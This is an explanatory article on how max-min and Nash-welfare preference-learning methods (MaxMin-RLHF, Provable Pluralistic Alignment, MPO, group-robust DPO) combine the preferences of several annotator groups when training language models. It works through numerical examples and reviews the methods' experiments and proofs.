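# What max-min and Nash-welfare preference-learning methods for language models actually equalize

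## How a language model is trained on the preferences of several groups

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then adjust its behavior, and one of their main tools is preference learning. People read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and the developers train the model to produce more responses like the ones people choose. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

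People, and sometimes whole groups, disagree about which responses are better. The standard procedure merges everyone's choices into one score per response. A newer family of methods fits a separate score for each group, then trains one model using all of those scores. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the max-min objective, which makes the lowest group's average score as high as possible. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies the Nash-welfare objective, which makes the product of the groups' average scores as high as possible. Both approaches aim to protect groups whose preferences are lost in a merged score, but how far they succeed depends on what the group scores measure.

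### From comparisons to a policy

An annotator is a person, or a model simulating a person, who says which of two responses is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the classic version of the procedure, which OpenAI used to produce InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The team trained a model on those answers, and this reference model was the starting point for preference training. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking contained 6 to 36 comparisons of two responses.

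A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It takes in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and gives out a single number $r(x,y)$, and the researchers fit it so that differences between scores predict the annotators' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the chance of preferring $y$ to $y'$ to be a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

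Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1/2 gives the higher-scoring one a 62% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice, so a choice predicted at 73% adds 0.31 and one predicted at 27% adds 1.31. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes no predictions. Ouyang and colleagues used that freedom to set the average score of the contractors' own answers to zero.

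The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. Training pushes the average reward up and charges a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Without the penalty the policy can drift toward text that scores well only because the reward model misjudges it. The best policy has a simple closed form, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain in their survey of the field. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward:

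$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model produces three responses equally often, and their scores are 1, 1/2 and 0, the trained policy produces them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time at $\beta = 1/2$. At $\beta = 0.05$, it almost always produces the highest-scoring one.

Developers still use variations of this approach in 2026. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels, so the judgments that went into that reward model carry over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks and also describes training toward the values in a written constitution.

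### What pooling does to disagreement

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A single reward model has one score to give each response, whoever is asking, so it has to absorb the remaining disagreement somehow. Chakraborty and colleagues write down how. If group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the comparisons and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $P_g$, the pooled data follow a weighted average:

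$$P(y \succ y') = \sum_g w_g \, P_g(y \succ y')$$

The loss is lowest when the reward model matches this average as closely as its scores allow. Each group's weight in the average is its share of the data, so a group that makes up half of the population but supplies a tenth of the comparisons gets a weight of one tenth. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to correct reward models for differences between raters, describes naive pooling as fitting an average rater who corresponds to no individual annotator.

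A model can match the average preference across groups exactly and still be badly wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. A model that predicts 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second is badly wrong about both, but its average prediction of 0.5 is exactly right.

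Pooling also discards how much a choice matters to the person who makes it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited comparisons of every pair, the pooled reward ranks responses by their average chance of beating another response, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit. Their example is a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the students have high incomes, and that including the information lowers the benefit to each of them by 0.05 units and raises it by one unit for each of the other 20%. The average student gains 0.16 units. But if everyone picks the response that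 is better for them, 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out, and a policy trained on the pooled reward learns to omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons that hide who made them.

### Three responses and two groups

Zhong and colleagues give a small example in which pooling goes wrong. Two groups of equal size compare three responses, A, B and C. Each number below is a group reward, the score that a reward model fitted to one group's comparisons gives to a response.

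| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, group 1 picks A over C 73% of the time and group 2 does so 27% of the time, which pools to 50%. For both A over B and B over C, the figures are 62% and 38%, which also pool to 50%. Every pooled comparison is an even split, just as it would be if everyone were indifferent among the three responses, so the best single reward model gives all three the same score.

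When the answers have equal scores, training does not change the policy. If the reference model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the closed form above gives those same percentages after training, so the data has not made the compromise more likely.

A small imbalance in the data also breaks the tie. If group 1 supplies 60% of the comparisons, the pooled scores rank A above B and B above C, with gaps of only about 0.09. Even so, with a reference model that produces all three equally often and a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.05$), the trained policy answers A 85% of the time, B 13% and C 2%.

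Group labels remove the tie because researchers can then fit one reward model to group 1's comparisons and another to group 2's. This recovers the rewards in the table up to an additive constant for each group. In the table, each group's least favored response has a reward of zero.

### Mean, product and minimum

A policy may produce different responses on different occasions, so the natural thing to compare is an average. The group value is the average group reward of the responses that the policy produces:

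$$V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

A policy that always answers A has a value of 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. Somebody then has to decide how to turn several group values into one number that training can push up. Zhong and colleagues take their options from a family that welfare economists use, the power means. For $M$ groups with positive values,

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M} V_g^{\,\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

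At $\alpha = 1$, the power mean is the ordinary mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, $(V_1 V_2 \cdots V_M)^{1/M}$. Maximizing the geometric mean is equivalent to maximizing the product, which is the Nash-welfare objective. As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, the power mean becomes the minimum, and maximizing that is the max-min objective. Lowering $\alpha$ shifts weight toward the groups with low values. For example, two groups with values 1 and 1/4 have a mean of 0.63, a geometric mean of 0.5, a power mean of 0.27 at $\alpha = -10$, and a minimum of 0.25.

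The Nash-welfare and max-min objectives can rank the same policies differently. For example, one policy might give the first group a utility of 1 and the second 0.25, while another gives both groups 0.45. The Nash-welfare objective favors the unequal policy, whose geometric mean is 0.5 against 0.45, because the first group's gain is proportionally larger than the second group's loss. The max-min objective favors the equal policy, whose minimum is 0.45 against 0.25, and would do so however much the first group gained from the unequal one. *APPA* (2026) proposes a rule between simple averaging and max-min, arguing that averaging tends to favor majority groups and that max-min ignores useful information from every group except the worst-off.

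In the three-response example the options come out as follows.

| Policy | Value for group 1 | Value for group 2 | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A or C by a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

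The mean cannot distinguish between policies here, since the two values add up to 1 under every policy. The product and the minimum both rule out the one-sided policies, but neither singles out B, because any policy that answers A and C equally often also gives each group 0.5. This includes a policy that never offers the compromise and gives every user either their favorite or least favorite response. Zhong and colleagues get B as the unique answer because they restrict this part of their analysis to policies that always give the same response to the same prompt.

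### The minimum of what?

Everything in that table depends on the rewards at the top of the example, which came from a model fitted to recorded choices. A claim that a method raises the worst-off group could therefore refer to any of three quantities.

- **Fit** is how well a model predicts a group's recorded choices, measured by a loss.
- **Agreement** is how far a group's annotators endorse the model's responses, measured by win rate, rating or match with the group's own answers.
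- **Well-being** is how well the members of a group fare, whatever they chose or said.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) stress part of this distinction in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They bound how far each group's average utility can fall below the best that a single fixed distribution over responses could give that group, and contrast this with methods that minimize the highest training loss among the groups.

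Agreement and well-being are harder to separate, because the data usually contain only choices. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written the prompts they judged, so a contractor could misjudge what the user wanted. They described InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The value of agreement also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers' own views, annotators who supply evidence, and annotators who have authority because they represent the public. When a minority of annotators has very different preferences, there is little reason to adjust for this if annotators stand in for the designers, but weighting by group may be warranted if they supply evidence or represent the public.

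A variant of the Pell Grant example shows how reward-model fit, agreement with annotators, and student outcomes can diverge. Suppose that low-income students annotate for their own group, and that most of them choose the shorter answer without the grant because they wrongly assume that they would not qualify. A reward model that predicts nearly all of these choices fits them very well. A policy that explains the grant anyway loses most comparisons, so agreement is low, but more of the students can pay for college. A policy that leaves the grant out wins most comparisons, but some of the students lose their place at college. The fit is the same for both policies because the reward model is the same. Max-min training that starts from this reward model and finds these students to be the worst-off group will push the policy toward leaving the grant out.

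## Maximizing the minimum or the product of group rewards

MaxMin-RLHF starts from comparisons that record who made each choice but not which group that person belongs to, so its first task is to find the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting several models to data when nobody knows which model each piece of data belongs to. They fix the number of groups in advance, start with one reward model per group, and alternate between two steps until the assignments settle:

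1. Put each annotator in the group whose reward model gives that annotator's choices, taken together, the highest probability.
2. Refit each group's reward model to the comparisons of the annotators now in that group.

In the three-response example, an annotator who picks A over B, B over C and A over C is assigned to group 1. Group 1's reward model gives those choices probabilities of 62%, 62% and 73%, which multiply to 28%, while group 2's model gives them 38%, 38% and 27%, which multiply to 4%. But under the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes choose the response with the lower score. With only these three comparisons per person, and ties broken at random, about 27% of group 1's annotators would be assigned to group 2 even if both reward models were exactly right. The clustering therefore needs many comparisons from each annotator. The groups it finds are sets of people who make similar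 choices, and they may not match any social group.

Once the reward models are ready, training repeats a loop:

1. Estimate every group's value under the current policy, averaging over prompts and responses.
2. Find the group with the lowest value.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, less the penalty for leaving the reference model. The update uses proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.
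4. Return to step 1.

The loop aims at the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; V_g(\pi) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is the same for every group, so it does not affect which group has the lowest reward. When two groups compete, the loop raises one group's reward until the other group falls behind, then switches. Each group's share of the updates then works like a weight on its reward.

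Chakraborty and colleagues' case against pooling rests on a lower bound. For a group $g$ that supplies a share $w_g$ of the comparisons, they compare the policy trained on pooled data with a policy trained for that group alone. Measured by the group's own reward, less the penalty, the pooled policy falls short by at least

$$c\,\varepsilon_g\,(1-w_g)$$

Here $c$ depends on $\beta$ and on the features that the reward model uses, and $\varepsilon_g$ measures how far the group's choice probabilities differ from everyone else's. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks, and it is still positive when two groups supply equal shares. But any policy that serves several groups at once, including a max-min policy, falls short of the comparison policy when the groups disagree. In the three-response example, the max-min policy gives each group 0.5, while a separate policy for each group would give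 it 1.

### What the experiments compared

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write movie reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a majority that preferred positive reviews and supplied 80% of the comparisons, and a minority that preferred short reviews and supplied the other 20%. A sentiment classifier made the majority's choices, and review length determined the minority's. Standard training on the pooled comparisons produced reviews that were positive but long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a mild test, because a review can easily be both and each simulated group was nearly indifferent to what the other cared about. It is harder to find a compromise between groups that want opposite things.

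The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, using written descriptions of what each group preferred. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. When the users were split evenly between two groups, the clustering placed all of them correctly after four rounds.

The team then varied the mix of users and fitted a single pooled reward model to each mix. The table shows how often each model predicted test users' choices.

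| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

The pooled model loses most of its accuracy on the minority's choices as soon as the groups become unequal. At 2:1 it predicts those choices no better than chance, and at 10:1 it does worse than chance. Its accuracy on the majority's choices rises about six points at 2:1 and doesn't improve further at higher ratios.

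Finally, the team trained policies for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 judge how often each policy beat the original Tulu2-7B by each group's standards. In the 1:1 mix, the "majority" and "minority" are the same size, and the labels only show which group shrinks in the other mixes.

| Win rate (%) | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1, majority | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
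| Pair 1, minority | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Pair 2, majority | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Pair 2, minority | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Pair 3, majority | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Pair 3, minority | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

Max-min training raises the minority's win rate by an average of 11.8 points over the 10:1 baseline. But the max-min policy learned from an even mix of users, so this comparison changes both the balance of the data and the rule for combining the groups. The 1:1 baseline, which balances the data but keeps a single pooled reward model, gains 7.5 of the 11.8 points. The max-min rule and the separate reward models together account for the other 4.3.

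Those 4.3 points are hard to distinguish from noise. With only 50 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. Even if all the runs are treated as independent, the average difference over three pairs has a standard error of nearly six points. Max-min training beat the 1:1 baseline in all six rows, which is some evidence in its favor, though the two rows of each pair come from the same policies. The results show fairly clearly that lopsided data hurts a minority, but they are weak evidence that the max-min rule helps once the data are balanced.

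### The pessimistic product

The Nash-welfare method, by contrast, takes the groups as given, and the aim is to determine how many comparisons are enough to find a good policy. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) presented the first version in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, and a 2026 revision, retitled *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, changed several parts. The method has four steps.

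The first step fits all the group reward models together. Each response is represented by $d$ known features, such as the numbers in the last layer of a language model, and a group's reward is a weighted sum of them. Because fitting $d$ weights separately for every group takes a lot of data, the researchers assume that all groups' weights are combinations of the same $k$ patterns, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. With 24 groups, 24 features and 3 patterns, there are 144 numbers to estimate instead of 576, and every group's comparisons help estimate the patterns.

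The second step draws a confidence set around each group's estimated weights, a range that contains the true weights with high probability. The third step gives every policy a pessimistic score, the lowest product of group values that any weights inside the confidence sets would imply. The last step picks the policy with the highest score. Pessimism matters because a reward model can be badly wrong about responses unlike any that the annotators compared. Those responses have a wide range of possible rewards, so policies that favor them get low scores. The product also requires positive group values, so each group needs a zero point. The 2024 version uses the group's lowest reward for each prompt, and the revision uses a constant.

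The main result bounds how far the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ falls below the best one $\pi^*$. With $J$ for Nash welfare, $M$ for the number of groups, $n$ for the number of comparisons per group and $\delta$ for the accepted chance of failure, the revised bound is, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(k^2 + \frac{d\,k^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}$$

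Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The term $k^2$ accounts for the error in locating each group among the shared patterns. The middle term accounts for the error in learning the patterns, which is split among all $M$ groups. $C^*$ is large when the comparisons include few responses like those the best policy would give. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about $C^*\sqrt{k/n}$, so their bound is within a factor of roughly $\sqrt{k}$ of the best possible when there are many groups.

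Sharing patterns helps only when there are many groups. Separate fitting has an error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the 2024 version notes that joint fitting improves on this when $k^2$ is much smaller than both $d$ and $M$. With two groups, as in most experiments with language models, the middle term alone exceeds $d$, so the bound does not guarantee any gain. The theorem also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model and the weighted-sum form are correct. It guarantees nearly the best product of group rewards, but not that a group's members are doing well when their group's reward is high.

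The revision includes two small simulations and no experiment with a language model. The main simulation has 24 groups in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible responses to each prompt, which makes 729 deterministic policies. Half of the groups supply twice as many comparisons as the others. The researchers compared their method with separate fitting and with pooling, weighting either every comparison or every group equally. Their method came closest to the best Nash welfare at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per group. Separate fitting improved with more data but stayed behind. Both kinds of pooling stopped improving well short of the best policy. In this simulation, unlike in the Tulu2-7B experiment, weighting the groups equally did not undo most of the damage. The researchers built the three clusters so that a single reward model could not represent them.

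Zhong and colleagues also consider preferences that no set of scores can explain, such as those of a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They average the groups' preference margins for each pair of responses, then look for a von Neumann winner, which is a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average. This method maximizes a minimum over rival lotteries rather than over groups, so it does not protect the worst-off group. In the three-response example, every averaged margin is zero, so even a policy that always answers A is a von Neumann winner.

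### What each optimum makes equal

Maximizing the minimum group reward equalizes rewards only among groups that compete. The following group rewards show why.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response D | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Response E | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Response F | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose the model can answer only D or E. The lower group reward is 0.3 under D and 0.2 under E, so D maximizes the minimum but leaves a gap of 0.6 between the groups. E would narrow the gap to 0.2 but give both groups lower rewards.

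Now suppose the choice is between D and F. Group 1 prefers F and group 2 prefers D. Always answering D gives a minimum of 0.3, and always answering F gives 0.2. A policy that answers D 40% of the time and F 60% of the time gives both groups the same reward, 0.48, which is the best possible minimum.

The general rule follows from a short argument. Suppose one group is strictly below all the others, and some other policy would give it more. Following that other policy for a small share of the time would raise the lowest value, so the current policy cannot be the max-min one. At the optimum, then, either the lowest group already has the most that any policy could give it, or at least one other group ties with it. The same fact has a form that is useful for computation:

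$$\max_\pi \min_g V_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\lambda}\, \max_\pi \sum_g \lambda_g V_g(\pi)$$

The weights $\lambda_g$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and only groups tied for the lowest value can have a positive weight. A max-min policy therefore also maximizes the average of the group rewards with these weights.

The Nash-welfare objective instead balances percentage changes in the groups' values. Between D and F, the product of those values is highest when the policy answers D 86% of the time, which gives group 1 a value of 0.34 and group 2 a value of 0.80. Moving one more percentage point of probability to D would lower group 1's value by about 0.9% and raise group 2's by about 0.9%. At any other mix, some small change would raise one group's value by a larger percentage than it lowered the other's.

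With more groups, the condition is that no alternative policy $\pi'$ offers an average percentage gain:

$$\sum_{g=1}^{M} \frac{V_g(\pi') - V_g(\pi)}{V_g(\pi)} \;\le\; 0$$

This comes from maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the values, which is the same as maximizing their product. It also guarantees that, if no group can have a negative value, every group gets at least $1/M$ of the most it could get, measured from its zero. Zhong and colleagues cite this guarantee as one attraction of the Nash solution. With two groups, each gets at least half of its maximum, and in the example group 1 gets 0.34 out of a possible 0.6.

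In the A, B, C example, the compromise B ties with a coin flip between A and C under both objectives, but only because B is worth exactly 0.5 to each group. If B were worth 0.6 to each, maximizing either objective would mean always answering B. If B were worth 0.4, it would mean flipping the coin and never answering B, because the coin flip gives each group an average of 0.5. A method that must always give the same response to the same prompt would still pick B in that case, although both groups would score higher under the coin flip.

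The penalty for moving away from the reference model changes these results. Take a reference model that answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, which pooled training leaves unchanged. If $\beta$ is below about 0.48, max-min training moves it to 42.5% A, 15% B and 42.5% C. Each group's value is then 0.5, but the compromise, B, is still rare, and most users receive either their group's favorite response or its least favorite. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty is too large for the groups to reach equal values. The best policy answers A 65% of the time, B 13% and C 22%, which leaves group 1 at 0.71 and group 2 at 0.29.

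It is less clear how much the choice of rule matters with real people. Zhong and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment in which Bakker and others trained a language model to find statements that people with different views could agree on. Combining individual ratings by the mean, the product or the minimum led to similar average ratings and similar outcomes for the participants who dissented most. Zhong and colleagues attribute the similar results to the particular data, and object that the experiment ignored the choice of zero.

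### Does one group always decide?

At $\beta = 1$ in the last example, all the weight falls on group 2, so training for group 2 alone gives the max-min policy. If this were always so, max-min training would only require finding that one group and running ordinary training on its reward model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) state that it is always so in an appendix to *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. Their paper is mainly about training a model to be helpful while meeting safety constraints, and they leave the application to MaxMin-RLHF for future work.

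The paper's own formula makes the statement easy to test. For any weights on the groups, the highest weighted reward that a policy can reach, after the penalty, is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[e^{\,\sum_g \lambda_g r_g(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

The max-min optimum uses the weights that minimize $D$. Take the A, B, C example with a reference model that gives the three responses equally often and $\beta = 1$. With equal weights, every response has a weighted reward of 1/2, so $D = 0.50$. With all the weight on either group, $D = \ln\big((e + e^{1/2} + 1)/3\big) = 0.58$. $D$ is smallest at equal weights, so the statement is false in general.

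Making this mistake here would mean training for group 1 alone, which moves the policy to 51% A, 31% B and 19% C and lowers group 2's value to 0.34. After the penalty, the minimum is 0.26, compared with 0.50 for the reference model. The statement probably comes from reversing two steps. For a fixed policy, the minimum does fall on a single group, or on several that tie. But the policy changes with the weights, which makes $D$ a convex function whose lowest point can lie anywhere between the groups. Huang and colleagues' shortcut is correct when one group stays lowest even after training for it alone. This happens when the groups do not compete, or when the penalty keeps their values apart.

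### One prompt at a time, or on average

A language model answers many prompts, and the order of two operations matters. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over all prompts and then takes the minimum. The 2024 version of the Nash-welfare method combines the groups within each prompt and then averages the results over prompts. The revision averages first:

$$\text{2024: } \;\mathbb{E}_x \prod_g \big(r_g(x,\pi(x)) - r_g^0(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{2026: } \;\prod_g \mathbb{E}_x\, r_g(x,\pi(x))$$

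Here $\pi(x)$ is the policy's single response to prompt $x$, and $r_g^0(x)$ is the reward that counts as zero for group $g$ on that prompt. The 2026 formula leaves out the constant and the $M$th root of the geometric mean. Zhong and colleagues made the same change to their max-min variant.

Suppose half of the prompts are about taxes and half are about religion. The model can take group 1's side on taxes and group 2's side on religion. Taking a group's side gives that group a reward of 1 and the other group 0. On either subject, the model can instead give a neutral answer, which gives each group a reward of 0.4.

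Taking the minimum or the product within each prompt favors neutral answers everywhere, because a one-sided answer leaves one group with 0. Each group then has a value of 0.4. If we average each group's rewards over prompts first, the best policy takes group 1's side on taxes and group 2's side on religion, and each group has a value of 0.5. Neither order is obviously fairer. Averaging first lets each group give up one subject to win another, which helps when groups care about different subjects. Combining rewards within prompts protects every group on every subject but can lower the totals.

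Averaging first also makes the policy's treatment of one subject depend on how common the others are in training. If tax prompts become four times as common as religion prompts, the max-min policy takes group 1's side on only a quarter of the tax prompts and is neutral on the rest, even though nobody's view on taxes has changed. However, averaging first requires only one meaningful zero per group, whereas combining within prompts requires one for every group on every prompt.

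### Mixing finished policies

MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and then a long reinforcement-learning run that switches between groups. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid that run. Their method, mixing preference optimization, begins with one finished policy $\pi_g$ for each group, which ordinary preference training can supply. It then combines them by a weighted geometric mean:

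$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_g \pi_g(y\mid x)^{\lambda_g}$$

A short optimization finds the weights, using responses sampled from the reference model. The combined policy solves a max-min problem, but for different rewards from those in MaxMin-RLHF. For each group and each prompt, Wang and colleagues subtract a constant:

$$\tilde r_g(x,y) = r_g(x,y) - \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[e^{\,r_g(x,y')/\beta}\Big]$$

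They make this adjustment because a group with low rewards for every response would otherwise control the result. For example, group 1's reward is lower than group 2's for both D and E, so max-min training without the adjustment uses only group 1's rewards, which weakly favor D. Group 2's strong preference for D has no effect. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives D and E equal probability, the policy answers D 73% of the time without the adjustment and 92% of the time with it.

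The adjustment also changes what the method makes equal. The adjusted reward is exactly $\beta \ln(\pi_g/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_g$ is the policy trained for that group alone. Putting this into the max-min objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\tilde r_g\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_g)$$

So the method finds the policy that minimizes the largest divergence from any group's own policy. With two groups, the two divergences are equal. The method no longer uses a group's value in the original sense, and the policy it finds can be close to a group's own policy and still give that group a low reward.

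Wang and colleagues repeated the movie-review experiment with LLaMA 3.2-3B, and the weights settled at 0.386 for positive sentiment and 0.614 for brevity. In this repeat, pooled training neglected positive sentiment, whereas with GPT-2 it had neglected brevity. The same formula explains the mixed weights. With adjusted rewards, $D$ is exactly zero whenever one group has all the weight, and below zero for mixed weights unless the groups' policies are identical. This method therefore guarantees mixed weights, so the result is not evidence against the single-group statement, and the A, B, C example is the better test of it.

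A larger experiment with Qwen 2.5-7B replaced the groups of people with three qualities: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the reference model.

| Win rate (%), $\beta = 0.5$ | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| Equal mix of separately trained models | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

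At $\beta = 0.1$ the lowest win rates were closer together, at 46.3%, 44.6% and 44.8%, and all three methods lost to the reference model on helpfulness. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF does not isolate the effect of the mixing rule, because MaxMin-RLHF used other people's published reward models with a different normalization, while Wang and colleagues trained their own policies on the preference data. Their method clearly saves computation, since it needs no reinforcement learning to combine the policies, but it has to keep several policies in memory, and a new group requires finding the weights again.

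Other researchers are looking for algorithms that cover more rules at once. Xiong and Singh, whom Zhong and colleagues cite, presented projection optimization in 2025 as a general framework for training with several objectives or groups. The tests of MaxMin-RLHF and MPO described above were research experiments on models with at most about seven billion parameters.

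## Equal fit to each group's recorded choices

MaxMin-RLHF and the Nash-welfare method fit a reward model for each group and then combine the groups. Group-robust DPO applies the worst-group rule during fitting. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train a policy to minimize the largest group loss. They abbreviate the method GRPO, a name shared with an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm. The worst-off group here is the one whose recorded choices the model predicts worst, which is not necessarily the group that benefits least from the model's answers.

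### Training on the largest group loss

DPO stands for direct preference optimization, a method from 2023 that skips the separate reward model. It starts from the closed form for the best policy, solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss for each comparison, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected:

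$$\ell(\pi) = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $\beta = 1$ and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 80% and the loss is 0.22.

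Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all comparisons, so a group with more comparisons counts for more. Group-robust DPO first averages within each group, which gives a group loss $L_g$, and then solves

$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; L_g(\pi)$$

Training keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of that comparison's group by $e^{\eta \ell N/N_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ the group's own number. Then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
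3. Adjust the policy to lower the loss on that comparison, by an amount proportional to the group's weight times $N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. A group with a fifth of the data comes up in a fifth of the draws, but each draw counts five times, so its size gives it no advantage or disadvantage on average. Each group's weight depends on its accumulated loss over the whole run, so a group whose choices the model keeps predicting badly gets more and more influence. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest attainable value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof requires the loss to be convex, which it is when training changes only the last layer of the language model.

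### The group's label is part of the prompt

Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to every prompt. The resulting group-conditioned policy can give two groups different answers to the same question. In the A, B, C example, it can give A to group 1 and C to group 2, so each group gets its favorite response.

So the groups no longer have to compromise. Ramesh and colleagues prove a result that makes this explicit, though they use it to show that two derivations lead to the same loss. They take the max-min objective with the penalty, let the policy depend on the group, and show that the ordinary closed form solves it. The policy that is best for each group separately is also best for the worst-off group, so taking the minimum does not change the solution.

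Removing the labels does not make the method favor a compromise either. In the same example, a policy without labels minimizes the largest group loss by scoring all three responses equally, exactly as pooled training does, so the compromise B becomes no more likely. Both group losses are then 0.693, the loss from assigning 50% probability to each choice, whereas with labels both can fall to 0.636.

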